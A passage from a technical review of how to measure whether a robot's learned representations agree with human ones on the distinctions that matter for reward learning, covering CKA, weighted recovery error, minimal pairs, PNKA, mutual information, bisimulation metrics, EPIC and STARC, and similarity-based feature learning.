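The correlation also disappeared in a more controlled comparison. Demircan and colleagues compared networks that had the same designs, were trained on the same 15 million captioned images, and differed only in their training objective. SimCLR teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, while CLIP uses the captions. The SimCLR networks had a higher CKA with the 49-number lists, but the CLIP networks predicted people's choices better and learned the tasks more accurately. The captions may have given CLIP extra information, but choosing between these networks by their CKA would still have meant picking the worse ones.

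The relation to other tests of similarity to people was equally uneven:

| Test of similarity to people | Correlation with the fit to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS | 0.54 |
| The same choices, after a learned linear transformation | 0.61 |
| Similarity ratings of animals, fruit and vegetables | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices of which of two images is closer to a third | none found |
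| Agreement on which parts of an image matter for recognising the object | −0.48 |

The first two tests use the same collection of photographs as the learning tasks, and the rewards came from odd-one-out choices, so some correlation was to be expected. The last row covers only networks trained to classify labelled images. Whether an overall score predicts reward learning at all can evidently depend on which human judgments go into it.

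### Does raising the score improve learning?

Demircan and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had deliberately made more human-like, using three methods. Harmonization trains a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. DreamSim trains it on people's judgments of which images look alike. gLocal, from *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, uses the THINGS choices to learn a transformation of the network's representation while trying to preserve its local structure.

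None of the three consistently improved the fit to people's choices, and DreamSim made it worse. gLocal raised the CKA with the 49-number lists for most networks, but improved the fit for only some of them. Harmonization and gLocal did increase average accuracy on the learning tasks. For a robot learning a reward, accuracy is arguably more important than making the same mistakes as people. Because gLocal had already used similarity judgments from THINGS, it's unclear how far its gains would carry over to rewards that don't come from THINGS.

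A follow-up, *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026), used the same tasks but no human data in training. The researchers trained a model on thousands of small tasks, such as learning from a few examples which images show fabric. During training, the model learned a linear transformation of an existing encoder's representations. The researchers compared the transformed representations with the originals for four encoders.

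The transformation improved agreement with people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS for all four encoders. In the reward task, it clearly improved the fit to people's choices only for MAE and DINOv3. For the image-text networks CLIP and SigLIP2, the probability that the transformed version explained people's choices better was close to even, at 0.51 and 0.55. These two encoders may already have represented the relevant properties well enough. If so, the transformation raised their overall scores without affecting reward learning.

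A very crude training signal can also produce a very high score. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) used the three main directions of variation in an existing network's representations to sort photographs into eight broad groups. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only the group. These networks had higher RSA scores with human similarity judgments than CLIP and DINOv3.

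A label with eight possible values contains at most three bits of information about an image. Training on such labels doesn't directly teach a network to tell a knife in a drawer from a knife at the counter's edge, though the network might still learn to represent the difference. CLIP networks were among the best at predicting people's choices in the 2023 reward task. It seems no one has tested whether Mehta and Bonner's networks would do even better, as their similarity scores suggest.

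Related evidence from language models suggests that the choice of what to compare matters a great deal. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained open models to follow one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. They then tried to predict these changes from how similar the values were to each other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used a model's internal activations on examples of behaviour that followed or violated each value, and reached 0.45. The study doesn't involve human similarity judgments, so it doesn't test overall scores directly. But Wynn and colleagues' raters also compared short written descriptions, so their judgments may be a poor guide to how values generalise in behaviour.

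### The experiment that is still missing

In all these studies, the overall score and agreement on the reward-relevant distinction can change together. When Wynn and colleagues blended a model's table with the human one, every similarity moved towards its counterpart in the human table, including those that separate moral from immoral actions. Demircan and colleagues' networks differ in many ways. The results therefore don't show whether learning improved because of the overall score or because of the few similarities that the reward depended on.

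To separate the two, an experiment would have to hold the overall score fixed and vary only the agreement on the relevant distinction. None of the studies above does this, but Wynn and colleagues' data would make it fairly easy. Researchers could make two damaged copies of the human similarity table. The first would lose most of the differences between moral and immoral actions, and the second would lose differences unrelated to morality, such as whether the action takes place at home or at work. The researchers would adjust the damage until both copies had the same rank correlation with the original, then run the same learner on each. If the overall score is what matters, the learner should do about equally well on new actions with either copy. If it does much worse with the first, the score has missed the difference that matters for learning.

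It would be just as useful to do the opposite and compare two tables that agree with people equally well about morality but have very different overall scores. If the learner with the higher score still did better on new actions, general similarity would have a benefit of its own, perhaps because it helps the learner work out which differences between actions the feedback is about.

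## How can agreement be measured only on the distinctions that matter?

This experiment requires a score that measures agreement only on the distinction that determines reward. Such a score is much easier to construct if we know the distinction, so we will assume for now that it is between safe and unsafe kitchens.

A robot can get this distinction wrong because its encoder doesn't represent safety, or because its learned reward responds to something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Bobu and colleagues designed their definition of alignment to discourage both errors, but most of the measures below detect only the first.

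### Weighting the recovery error by the reward

The recovery error measures how badly the best linear map of the robot's representation predicts the human one. It counts a mistake about lighting as much as a mistake of the same size about safety. A weighted version counts only the part of the error that changes the reward.

Suppose the reward is linear in the human representation, so that r(s) = wᵀH(s), where w lists how much each human feature matters. (Assume that both representations and the reward have an average of zero, which avoids a constant term.) An error e in the predicted features then changes the reward by wᵀe, and the weighted recovery error is

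min over F of Σ [wᵀ(F·R(s) − H(s))]².

This turns out to be something simpler:

1. Multiplying out the bracket gives wᵀF·R(s) − wᵀH(s).
2. wᵀF is a single row of weights, one for each number in the robot's representation. Call it v. With a suitable F, v can be any row of weights.
3. wᵀH(s) is the reward r(s).
4. The measure is therefore min over v of Σ [v·R(s) − r(s)]².

For one linear reward, weighted recovery error is the error from an ordinary linear regression of the reward on the robot's representation. This regression doesn't use the human representation H, so people only have to rate some states, and nobody has to collect similarity judgments or guess what H contains.

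In the example with ten features, where safety has a variance of 0.25 and each of the others has a variance of 1, the two versions of the error rank the robots very differently:

| Robot | Share of the human representation not recovered | Share of the safety reward not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A (everything except safety) | 2.7% | 100% |
| Robot without lighting | 10.8% | 0% |
| Robot B (safety only) | 97.3% | 0% |

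A new reward doesn't require a new fit, because the F that minimises the ordinary recovery error also minimises the weighted one, whatever w is. Researchers can fit F once and calculate C, the covariance matrix of the remaining errors. The average weighted error for any linear reward is wᵀCw. For example, suppose a family gives safety a weight of 4 and lighting a weight of 1. The reward has a variance of 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5. Robot A misses 4 of this, or 80%, and the robot without lighting misses 20%. Averaging wᵀCw over rewards that point in random directions gives the ordinary recovery error, up to a constant factor, so the ordinary error is the right measure for someone who considers every direction equally likely to matter.

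Bobu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared rewards in a similar way. Rewards built on features that people had taught the robot one at a time had a third of the error of rewards built on the robot's raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the two kinds of reward had about the same error.

The weighted error is still an average over the test states, so a rare distinction has little effect on it. In the errand example, where 1% of trips crossed the play mat, a readout that ignores the mat misses less than 4% of the variance in the reward. A test set with equal numbers of trips across and around the mat would raise that share to 50%.

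The simplification also assumes a linear reward. If a knife at the counter's edge is dangerous only when a toddler can reach it, the reward depends on the product of two features, and no fixed w describes it. Researchers can still regress the reward on the robot's representation, but a poor fit could mean either that the encoder lacks one of the features or that it has both but doesn't combine them.

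### Projecting onto the relevant direction

Deleting the other nine features from the human table does not make CKA a measure of agreement on safety. A robot whose representation is identical to people's has variances of nine 1s and a 0.25, while the human variances after the deletion are nine 0s and a 0.25. The score is 0.0625 / (0.25 × 3.010) = 0.083, which would wrongly suggest that the robot knows almost nothing about safety.

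| Robot | CKA on everything | Only the human side projected | Both sides projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to people | 1 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Robot A | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot B | 0.083 | 1 | 1 |

Projecting only the human side measures how much of the robot's variation is due to safety. Every other feature lowers the score, even if the learned reward never uses it. The score is also a poor test for irrelevant features, because a robot that does many tasks needs features that are irrelevant to any given task.

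One remedy is to project each side down to one number per kitchen. For the human side, this number is safety. For the robot, it is the combination of values in its representation that best predicts safety. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two numbers. The other remedy is to regress safety on the robot's representation, which gives the share of the variance in safety that the representation can explain. With a single relevant direction and a linear readout, both remedies give the same value, which is one minus the share not recovered in the earlier table.

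When several directions are relevant, the original problem can recur after projection. If lighting and safety both matter, the human list after projection is 1 for lighting and 0.25 for safety. A robot that represents lighting but not safety gets a CKA of 1/√1.0625 = 0.97. Scaling each direction by its weight in the reward before computing the score corrects this. With the family's weights of 4 for safety and 1 for lighting, the same robot scores 0.24.

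Sometimes researchers have to find the relevant direction in both systems. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, did this for recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys and for image classifiers:

1. Take two categories, such as cars and faces, and find the direction in each system that best separates them.
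2. Record each image's position along that direction. This is its *decision variable*, and a value near the midpoint means that the image is hard to classify.
3. Within each category, correlate the positions in one system with those in the other. Average the result over all categories and pairs.

Both systems can sort the images almost perfectly and still have a low correlation, because they may find different images difficult.

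Noise in the recordings also lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues correct for it. They split each system's neurons or units into halves, then divide the typical correlation between halves of different systems by the typical correlation between two halves of the same system. If halves of different systems correlate at 0.4 and halves of the same system at 0.8, the corrected value is 0.5. The corrected value between the two monkeys was 0.57. The 43 networks averaged only 0.29 with the monkeys, and more accurate networks tended to score lower.

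For a safety reward, this method has two drawbacks. The best separating direction is unstable when there are many dimensions and few images, so Qian and colleagues first reduce every representation to its 25 largest principal components. This step could remove a safety feature that has little variance. They report that their results are robust to it, but their categories were ordinary objects. The method also measures agreement on differences within each category, which is useful if some unsafe kitchens are worse than others but irrelevant if the reward gives all of them −10.

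### Pairs that differ in a single feature

Projection requires fitting a direction to data. A more direct test is to show the robot two situations that are identical except for the relevant feature and check whether their representations differ. Linguists call such pairs *minimal pairs*.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used this test on a simulated robot that steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The robot plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts how its representation will change after an action. A safety filter checks each planned action and makes the ball brake if the action seems likely to end in a collision.

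The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different position, so that the action led to a collision in one scene and was safe in the other. They compared three filter designs. The first puts a safety classifier on the world model's frozen representation, the second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. For a fair comparison, they set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

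| Design | Distance within a pair, relative to the distance between pairs | Pairs the filter separated | All hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 0.00001 | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with labels | 0.011 | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.88 | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The camera images show the block, but the frozen world model's representation has almost no trace of it. The model's filter still meets the 2% target because most hazards involve walls, and the filter can avoid those from the ball's position. Here too, the average doesn't show that the representation is missing the block, even though it covers only hazards.

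Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little. Including the relevant distinction in the training data may therefore not be enough, although Mootz and colleagues tested only one world model in one maze.

Pairs can also test for the second error, a reward that responds to irrelevant features. For this purpose the two scenes should have the same true reward, and the researcher measures how much the learned reward changes between them. Suppose an encoder records lighting as +1 or −1 but safety only as +0.1 or −0.1. The true reward is +1 for a safe kitchen and −1 for an unsafe one, and in 90% of the training kitchens the bright ones are safe and the dim ones unsafe. The robot fits a linear reward by minimising the average squared error plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. The result is

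learned reward = 0.27 × safety + 0.58 × lighting,

with both features written as +1 or −1. The small signal for safety needs a weight of 10 to give the correct reward, and the penalty makes this too costly.

| Pair | Change in the true reward | Change in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, same lighting | 2 | 0.54 |
| Bright or dim, equally safe | 0 | 1.16 |

This robot prefers a bright, unsafe kitchen to a dim, safe one. Its reward gives safety too little weight, but its weighted recovery error is still zero because the encoder fully represents safety. Only the second row of the table shows that lighting affects the reward.

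A pair test can show that every pair is well separated even when a linear reward can't use the difference. This happens if the encoder's representation changes in a different direction for each pair, which researchers can check by comparing the directions across pairs. Exact pairs are easy to make in a simulator but much harder to make with photographs, where moving a knife may also change a shadow.

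Even if people represent two kitchens identically, noisy measurements of those representations will differ, so the estimated distance between them will be above zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, remove this bias with repeated measurements. They take the inner product of the differences measured in two sessions, instead of the squared length of the average difference. For example, if the measured difference is (0.3, −0.2) in one session and (−0.1, −0.3) in the next, the squared length of the average is 0.073, but the inner product is 0.03. If the true distance is zero and the noise is independent between sessions, the inner product averages zero.

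The corrected estimates vary more, especially with few repetitions. With two sessions and a true distance of zero, their variance is twice that of the ordinary estimates. The extra variance seems acceptable for a minimal pair, since the question is whether the distance is zero.

### A score for each item

Another way to avoid an overall average is to give every item its own score. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) introduce a measure called PNKA (Pointwise Normalized Kernel Alignment). It starts from the two tables of inner products that CKA compares. An item's row in each table describes its position relative to all the other items, and its score is the cosine between the two rows:

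PNKA(i) = cos(row i of the human table, row i of the robot's table).

Averaging these scores gives results similar to CKA. Kolling and colleagues tested PNKA on pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Such pairs usually have a CKA above 0.9, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed most often on these low-scoring images, and whenever they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

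If 1% of kitchens are unsafe in the example with ten features that are each +1 or −1, PNKA gives Robot A a score above 0.99999 on the safe kitchens and 0.991 on the unsafe ones. A researcher who looks at the lowest scores will therefore find the unsafe kitchens. But a score of 0.991 by itself would hardly alarm anyone, so the ranking is more useful than the scores.

If half the kitchens are unsafe, the missing feature affects all items equally, so every kitchen gets exactly the same PNKA score, 0.949. Scores for single items are therefore most useful for rare distinctions, which are also the ones an average obscures most.

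### Fitting the features to human judgments

So far, the researcher chose the relevant features. Another approach lets people's judgments about one kind of item select the features. *Reweighting* gives each of the network's features a weight, so that the predicted similarity of items A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(A) · fᵢ(B),

where fᵢ(A) is the value of feature i for item A. More flexible versions also mix features through a full linear transformation. In Roads and Mozer (2020), *Transforming neural network visual representations to predict human judgments of similarity*, linear transformations raised the share of human choices about bird images that a network could predict from 72% to 89%.

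*Pruning* is stricter because it either keeps a feature unchanged or removes it, which makes the result easier to inspect. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, pruned the 4,096 features in a late layer of an image classifier. For each category, people had rated the similarity of every pair among 120 images. The algorithm ranked the features by how much each contributed to the match with these ratings, added them in that order and stopped where the match was best. The table shows the squared correlation between the human ratings and the network's similarities.

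| Category | All features | Selected features | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.34 | 0.60 | 869 |
| Transportation | 0.29 | 0.48 | 743 |
| Fruits | 0.08 | 0.19 | 626 |
| Furniture | 0.07 | 0.19 | 703 |
| Vegetables | 0.10 | 0.22 | 543 |

The selected sets overlapped little. Only one feature was in all five, and about 1,500 were in none. The sets for fruits and vegetables shared the most features, as expected. To check that the sets contained different information, not just copies of the same information, Bavaresco and colleagues used each set to represent 50,000 other images. The sets for fruits and vegetables organised these images in similar ways, while the set for furniture organised them very differently. In a second experiment, the sets selected for very similar items also differed from those selected for less similar items in the same category.

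If people rated how similar kitchens are in terms of danger, pruning could likewise select the features that best match those ratings. The overlap between these features and the ones a learned reward relies on might be informative, though none of these studies measured it.

The gains in the table are exaggerated because the same ratings guided the selection and determined the final score. Bavaresco and colleagues did this deliberately because earlier work had tested the method on new images. In that work, pruning improved the prediction for held-out animal images from 0.61 to 0.75.

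Any fitted measure must be tested on held-out items. A linear readout from 4,096 features can almost always reproduce any 120 numbers exactly, even random ones, so a perfect fit to 120 rated kitchens would be no evidence that the encoder represents safety. The researcher must hold out whole kitchens, because if only some pairs are held out, every kitchen still appears in the fitted data. The held-out kitchens should also break accidental correlations, such as between dim lighting and danger.

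Even a proper held-out test can't show which network is most like people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated participants whose representations they knew. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. They then used one of the transformed networks to generate new choices, with as much random variation as real people show. Finally, they fitted all 20 original networks to the simulated choices and tested them on new images.

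The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best, but it did so in less than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of choices to learn from. That is far better than the 5% expected from random guessing, though some networks systematically predicted best when others had generated the choices. Avitan and Golan attribute most of the errors to how the fitted transformations alter the distances between items.

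This is a serious problem for cognitive scientists who want to know how people represent objects, but it matters less for reward learning. If a linear readout reliably predicts safety in new and varied kitchens, the encoder contains the information needed to compute the reward, whether or not its representations resemble a human's.

### Information about a safety label

When people can label states as safe or unsafe, researchers can measure how much a representation reduces their uncertainty about the label. With Y for the label and X for the representation, the *mutual information* is

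I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

In this formula, H means entropy, not the human representation. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the reduction in uncertainty by H(Y) gives a score between 0 and 1. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate directly, so researchers train a classifier to predict the label from X and use its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. The resulting score is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information from X.

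If 10% of states are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. A classifier that gives every state a 10% chance of being unsafe also has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so its information score is 0. But if we take the likelier label as its prediction, it predicts "safe" for every state and has an accuracy of 90%.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used this score on a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. They compared an ordinary camera with an infrared camera, using a linear classifier on data that the encoders hadn't seen:

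| Measure | Ordinary camera | Infrared camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 98% | 99% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones. The ordinary camera looks almost adequate when judged by overall accuracy, but the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when it relied on that camera alone, and lifted it every time when it used both cameras.

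The result also depends on whether the label describes the present or the future. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera gave an information score of 0.96 for whether rice had spilled, since spilled rice is easy to see. But the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full. On more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the robot's model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. When reward depends on preventing spills, the test needs labels about the future, such as whether the current movement will cause a spill.

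A model with a low information score doesn't always behave badly either. Kim and colleagues trained another model that received only ordinary images but also had to predict the infrared ones. Its information score for overheating was 0.15, yet it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It couldn't detect when the wax was about to overheat, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely. This matters for choosing an action, but a test of the current label doesn't measure it.

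The maze study by Mootz and colleagues includes the action in its measure. They sort representations into 100 groups by similarity and actions into nine groups, and call each combination a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of safe moves that fall in the same cell as at least one hazardous move. Suppose one cell has 50 safe moves, another has 30 safe moves and one hazardous move, and a third has 20 safe moves and ten hazardous moves. The overlap is then 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazardous move must refuse both cells that contain hazardous moves, so it refuses at least half of the safe moves.

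The overlap was 96–97% for the frozen world model, 94–96% for the one trained with safety labels and 44–46% for the separate safety encoder. These values depend on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of representations, they fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, and if every move had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The measure should therefore only be used to compare encoders at the same resolution. It is also sensitive to wrong labels, because a single hazard label is enough for a whole cell to count as hazardous.

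A trained classifier can separate moves within a cell, so the actual filters were less cautious. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions, 16%. The other two refused 30% and 32%, and their overlap didn't correctly predict which of them would refuse more.

### Distances built from rewards and their consequences

Labels for single moves don't capture consequences further ahead. *Bisimulation metrics* take these into account by treating two states as similar if they give similar rewards now and lead to similar states later. For states s and t, one standard definition is

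d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W ].

Here a is an action, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and W is the average distance between the possible next states when we match them up as closely as possible. If each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states. The definition uses d to calculate d, but repeating the calculation from a starting guess of zero converges to a single answer.

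Suppose a pot of milk stands on a lit burner in one kitchen and on an unlit burner in another. Both kitchens have a reward of 1 now. If the robot leaves them alone, the milk in the first will boil over by the next step, giving a reward of −10, while the second will still have a reward of 1. If the task ends there and γ is 0.9, the distance between the two starting kitchens is at least 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The distance between two kitchens that differ only in cupboard colour is 0. The distance between two states limits how much the best achievable total reward can differ between them.

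We can look for pairs of states that are far apart in the bisimulation metric but have nearly the same representation in the robot's encoder. In each such pair, the encoder may have lost a distinction that has consequences. This is a better check than correlating the two sets of distances, as in RSA. Correlation can repeat the mistake of projecting only one side, since a robot that also represents cupboard colour would get a lower score. Computing the metric requires the reward and a model of what each action does, and both are hard to obtain for a real kitchen. If the recorded data contain no accidents, so that every reward is the same, all distances in the metric are zero.

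Another approach compares the learned reward with the true one. A simple correlation can be misleading here, because rewards with different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. For example, paying the robot for each step towards the sink and charging it as much for each step away doesn't change which plan is best, if discounting is handled correctly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes such differences before it compares two rewards:

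1. Replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
2. Do the same for the other reward.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

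Each trip in the errand example stands alone, so we can go straight to the last step. On the training trips, the reward that ignores the play mat has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward and a distance of 0.10 from it. If half the trips in the comparison crossed the mat, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38. The robot and its reward are the same in both cases, so how much the missing distinction affects the distance depends on which trips are compared.

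STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances are designed to give a stronger guarantee. They also remove differences that don't affect behaviour, then rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. A small STARC distance limits how much true reward a robot can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in the worst case. The limit includes a constant that depends on the environment and on how the distance weights different moves. If the distance gives very little weight to trips across the mat, the constant can be so large that the limit is too loose to be useful.

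Comparing rewards can reveal both errors, since the distance grows whether the learned reward ignores safety or responds to lighting, but it doesn't show which one occurred. Regressing the true reward on the robot's representation can help tell them apart. If even the best readout predicts safety badly in varied kitchens, the encoder probably lacks the feature or doesn't hold it in a usable form. If the best readout is good but the learned reward is far from the true one, as in the lighting example, the encoder is adequate and the developers should look at the feedback or the training method.

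## Can the relevant distinctions be chosen before the reward is known?

A score for agreement on safety is only useful to someone who already knows safety matters. The relevant subspace consists of the directions along which the reward changes, so finding it requires knowledge of the reward. But the robot is supposed to learn the reward, and it needs a suitable representation to do so. If a family could describe its whole reward in advance, it would have little need for a robot that learns from feedback.

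General similarity judgments don't avoid this circularity, because people have no fixed weights for the features they compare. Asked to pick the odd one out from a bread knife, a butter knife and a pair of scissors, someone about to lay the table would pick the scissors, but someone making the kitchen safe for a toddler would pick the butter knife. Researchers could ask people to judge with a toddler in mind, but they would then have already decided which reward to test.

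Still, nobody needs to know the exact reward to choose a test. It may be enough to know roughly which rewards are likely.

### Averages and worst cases over possible rewards

For a linear reward with weights w, the average squared error is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the errors in predicting the human features. If we don't know w, we can take the average or the maximum of this error over all w of length 1. We fix the length because multiplying a reward by ten would otherwise make its error look larger.

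Robot A's encoder has nine of the ten human features but lacks safety, which has a variance of 0.25. Its C therefore has 0.25 in one diagonal entry and zeros everywhere else.

1. **Average.** If w points in a random direction in ten dimensions, each squared weight averages 1/10, and the product of two different weights averages zero. The average error is the sum of the diagonal of C divided by ten, or 0.025. This is the recovery error per kitchen, divided by the number of human features.
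2. **Worst case.** The maximum of wᵀCw is the largest eigenvalue of C. For Robot A it is 0.25, and the reward that produces it depends on safety alone.

The table compares these values with the error for one particular family, which gives safety four times the weight of each other feature.

| Robot | Average over all directions | Worst direction | Family that cares about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
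| Robot A (everything except safety) | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Robot without lighting | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Robot B (safety only) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 |

Comparing the robots by their worst case doesn't help, because Robot A still comes out best. With w at a fixed length, a reward based only on safety varies less than one based only on lighting, so losing the safety reward counts as a smaller error. If we instead require all possible rewards to have the same variance, the worst case is a complete loss for every encoder missing even one feature, and all three robots get the same result.

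The last column ranks the robots correctly for this family. Robot A and the robot without lighting are equally good when safety has twice the weight of lighting, since 2² × 0.25 = 1. A developer who is confident that safety has more than twice the weight can choose between them without knowing anything else about the reward. If several rewards are possible, the developer can calculate the expected error by multiplying wᵀCw for each reward by that reward's probability and adding the results.

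### What the common scores average over

The usual similarity scores also amount to averages over possible rewards, though not very realistic ones. Harvey and colleagues start with a target z, which assigns a number to each item. They fit a linear readout of z from each of the two representations and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. This *decoding similarity* equals

zᵀ K_X K_Y z,

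where K_X and K_Y are tables of inner products between items, rescaled according to how the readout penalises large weights or large predictions. Averaging over random targets gives the trace of K_X K_z K_Y, where K_z is the average of zzᵀ. If K_z is the identity matrix and the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, the normalised result is linear CKA. If the penalty applies only to the size of the predictions, it is the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis, provided both representations have the same number of dimensions.

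When K_z is the identity, the target for one kitchen is unrelated to the target for any other. Two kitchens that differ only in the position of a spoon can then get completely different rewards. Real rewards are more regular, since most small changes to a kitchen don't matter.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). The worst case can't separate good encoders from bad ones, at least when the target can be anything. It is never above zero, even for two identical systems, because centring the representations makes the predictions zero for a target that is the same for every item.

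They suggest that fixed targets might make sense for particular comparisons, and leave this to future work. We can try it with the family that gives safety four times the weight of each other feature, using their reward as z:

| Readout | Robot A | Robot without lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights, as in CKA | 0.986 | 0.944 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.832 | 0.961 |

With CKA's penalty, Robot A still scores higher, even though the target is now the family's own reward. The penalty discourages giving safety the large weight it needs, so safety contributes very little to either system's predictions. The readout therefore needs both the right targets and the ability to use features with little variance.

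### Asking people which behaviours are alike

Developers still need a way to decide which features to consider. One idea is to learn them by asking people which of the robot's behaviours are similar, instead of asking about photographs of objects. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that brings its owner coffee. On some days the owner wants it to carry a favourite mug close to the table, so that the mug survives a fall. On other days steam from a meal obscures the robot's view, and it should stay well above the table. The reward changes, but height above the table is relevant in both cases, so a robot that has already learned this feature only needs to learn a new weight for it.

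SIRL stands for similarity-based implicit representation learning. It shows a person three movements of the robot and asks which two are most similar. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce the following loss:

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0).

P₁ and P₂ are the two similar movements, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between the representations of two movements. The loss is zero when N is further from both P₁ and P₂ than they are from each other, by at least the margin α.

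The researchers first tried this with simulated people in a small grid world and with a simulated robot arm. Each simulated person compared movements by four features. For the arm, these were its height above the table, the tilt of its hand, and its distances from a laptop and a person. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the four features from the frozen encoder, and the error of this regression is a version of the recovery error. With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL recovered the features better than any alternative in both environments. It also predicted preferences under 20 new rewards more accurately.

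Some of the alternative encoders were trained on the same number of queries about which movement people preferred. These encoders often did worse than one with random weights, possibly because they learned accidental correlations in the preferences. This is good evidence that general similarity judgments can help when a robot must learn many different rewards. But SIRL needs a lot of data. With 100 queries, it predicted preferences about the arm's movements no better than the random encoder did, and first training it on unlabelled movements didn't fix this.

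Ten real people, most with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity queries each. This version had only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The resulting encoder recovered them about twice as well as a random encoder. It also predicted people's preferences better, though the gain was much smaller than in the simulations. An encoder trained on nine people's answers worked almost as well for the tenth person.

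The study only partly avoids the circularity, because the researchers told participants about both features in advance and gave examples of preferences that might involve them. They acknowledge that they had almost engineered the participants' representations. Even so, some participants struggled to weigh one feature against the other, and some judged the same movements differently depending on the viewing angle.

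Rare distinctions are another problem. In the earlier example where 1% of kitchens are unsafe, safety changes about five answers in 1,000, and none of the simulations used more than 1,000 queries. Bobu and colleagues suggest using what the encoder has already learned to choose later queries. This could make the queries more informative about known features, but an encoder that doesn't represent safety can't help identify which kitchens to compare.

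### Lists from designers and language models

The most direct approach is for a designer to list the relevant features. A list is easy to inspect and discuss, and it can include hazards that have never occurred in the data. But designers forget features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that waters plants, for which a designer might well omit the distance between the watering can and the best pouring height.

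Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, point out that a robot fails at its task if its list of relevant features lacks a necessary one, and needs more demonstrations if the list contains unnecessary ones. They use a language model to write the list. The user describes a task in a sentence, and GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether each type of object and each colour is relevant. For "something that can hold water", the relevant objects are pans, bowls and containers. The software then hides everything else in the image from the robot. Peng and colleagues report that the resulting lists are similar to those people write and take a fraction of the time to produce.

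This works only if the user's description gives some hint of what matters. A person who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep away from electronics, but is unlikely to mention it. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for such unstated preferences in people's demonstrations:

1. Find two demonstrations that differ although the language model's list of relevant features is the same for both. For example, a person steers the robot straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill.
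2. Ask the language model which preferences could explain the difference and how likely each one is.
3. If one explanation is much more likely than the rest, use it. Otherwise, ask the person.
4. Ask the language model for a new list that takes this preference into account.

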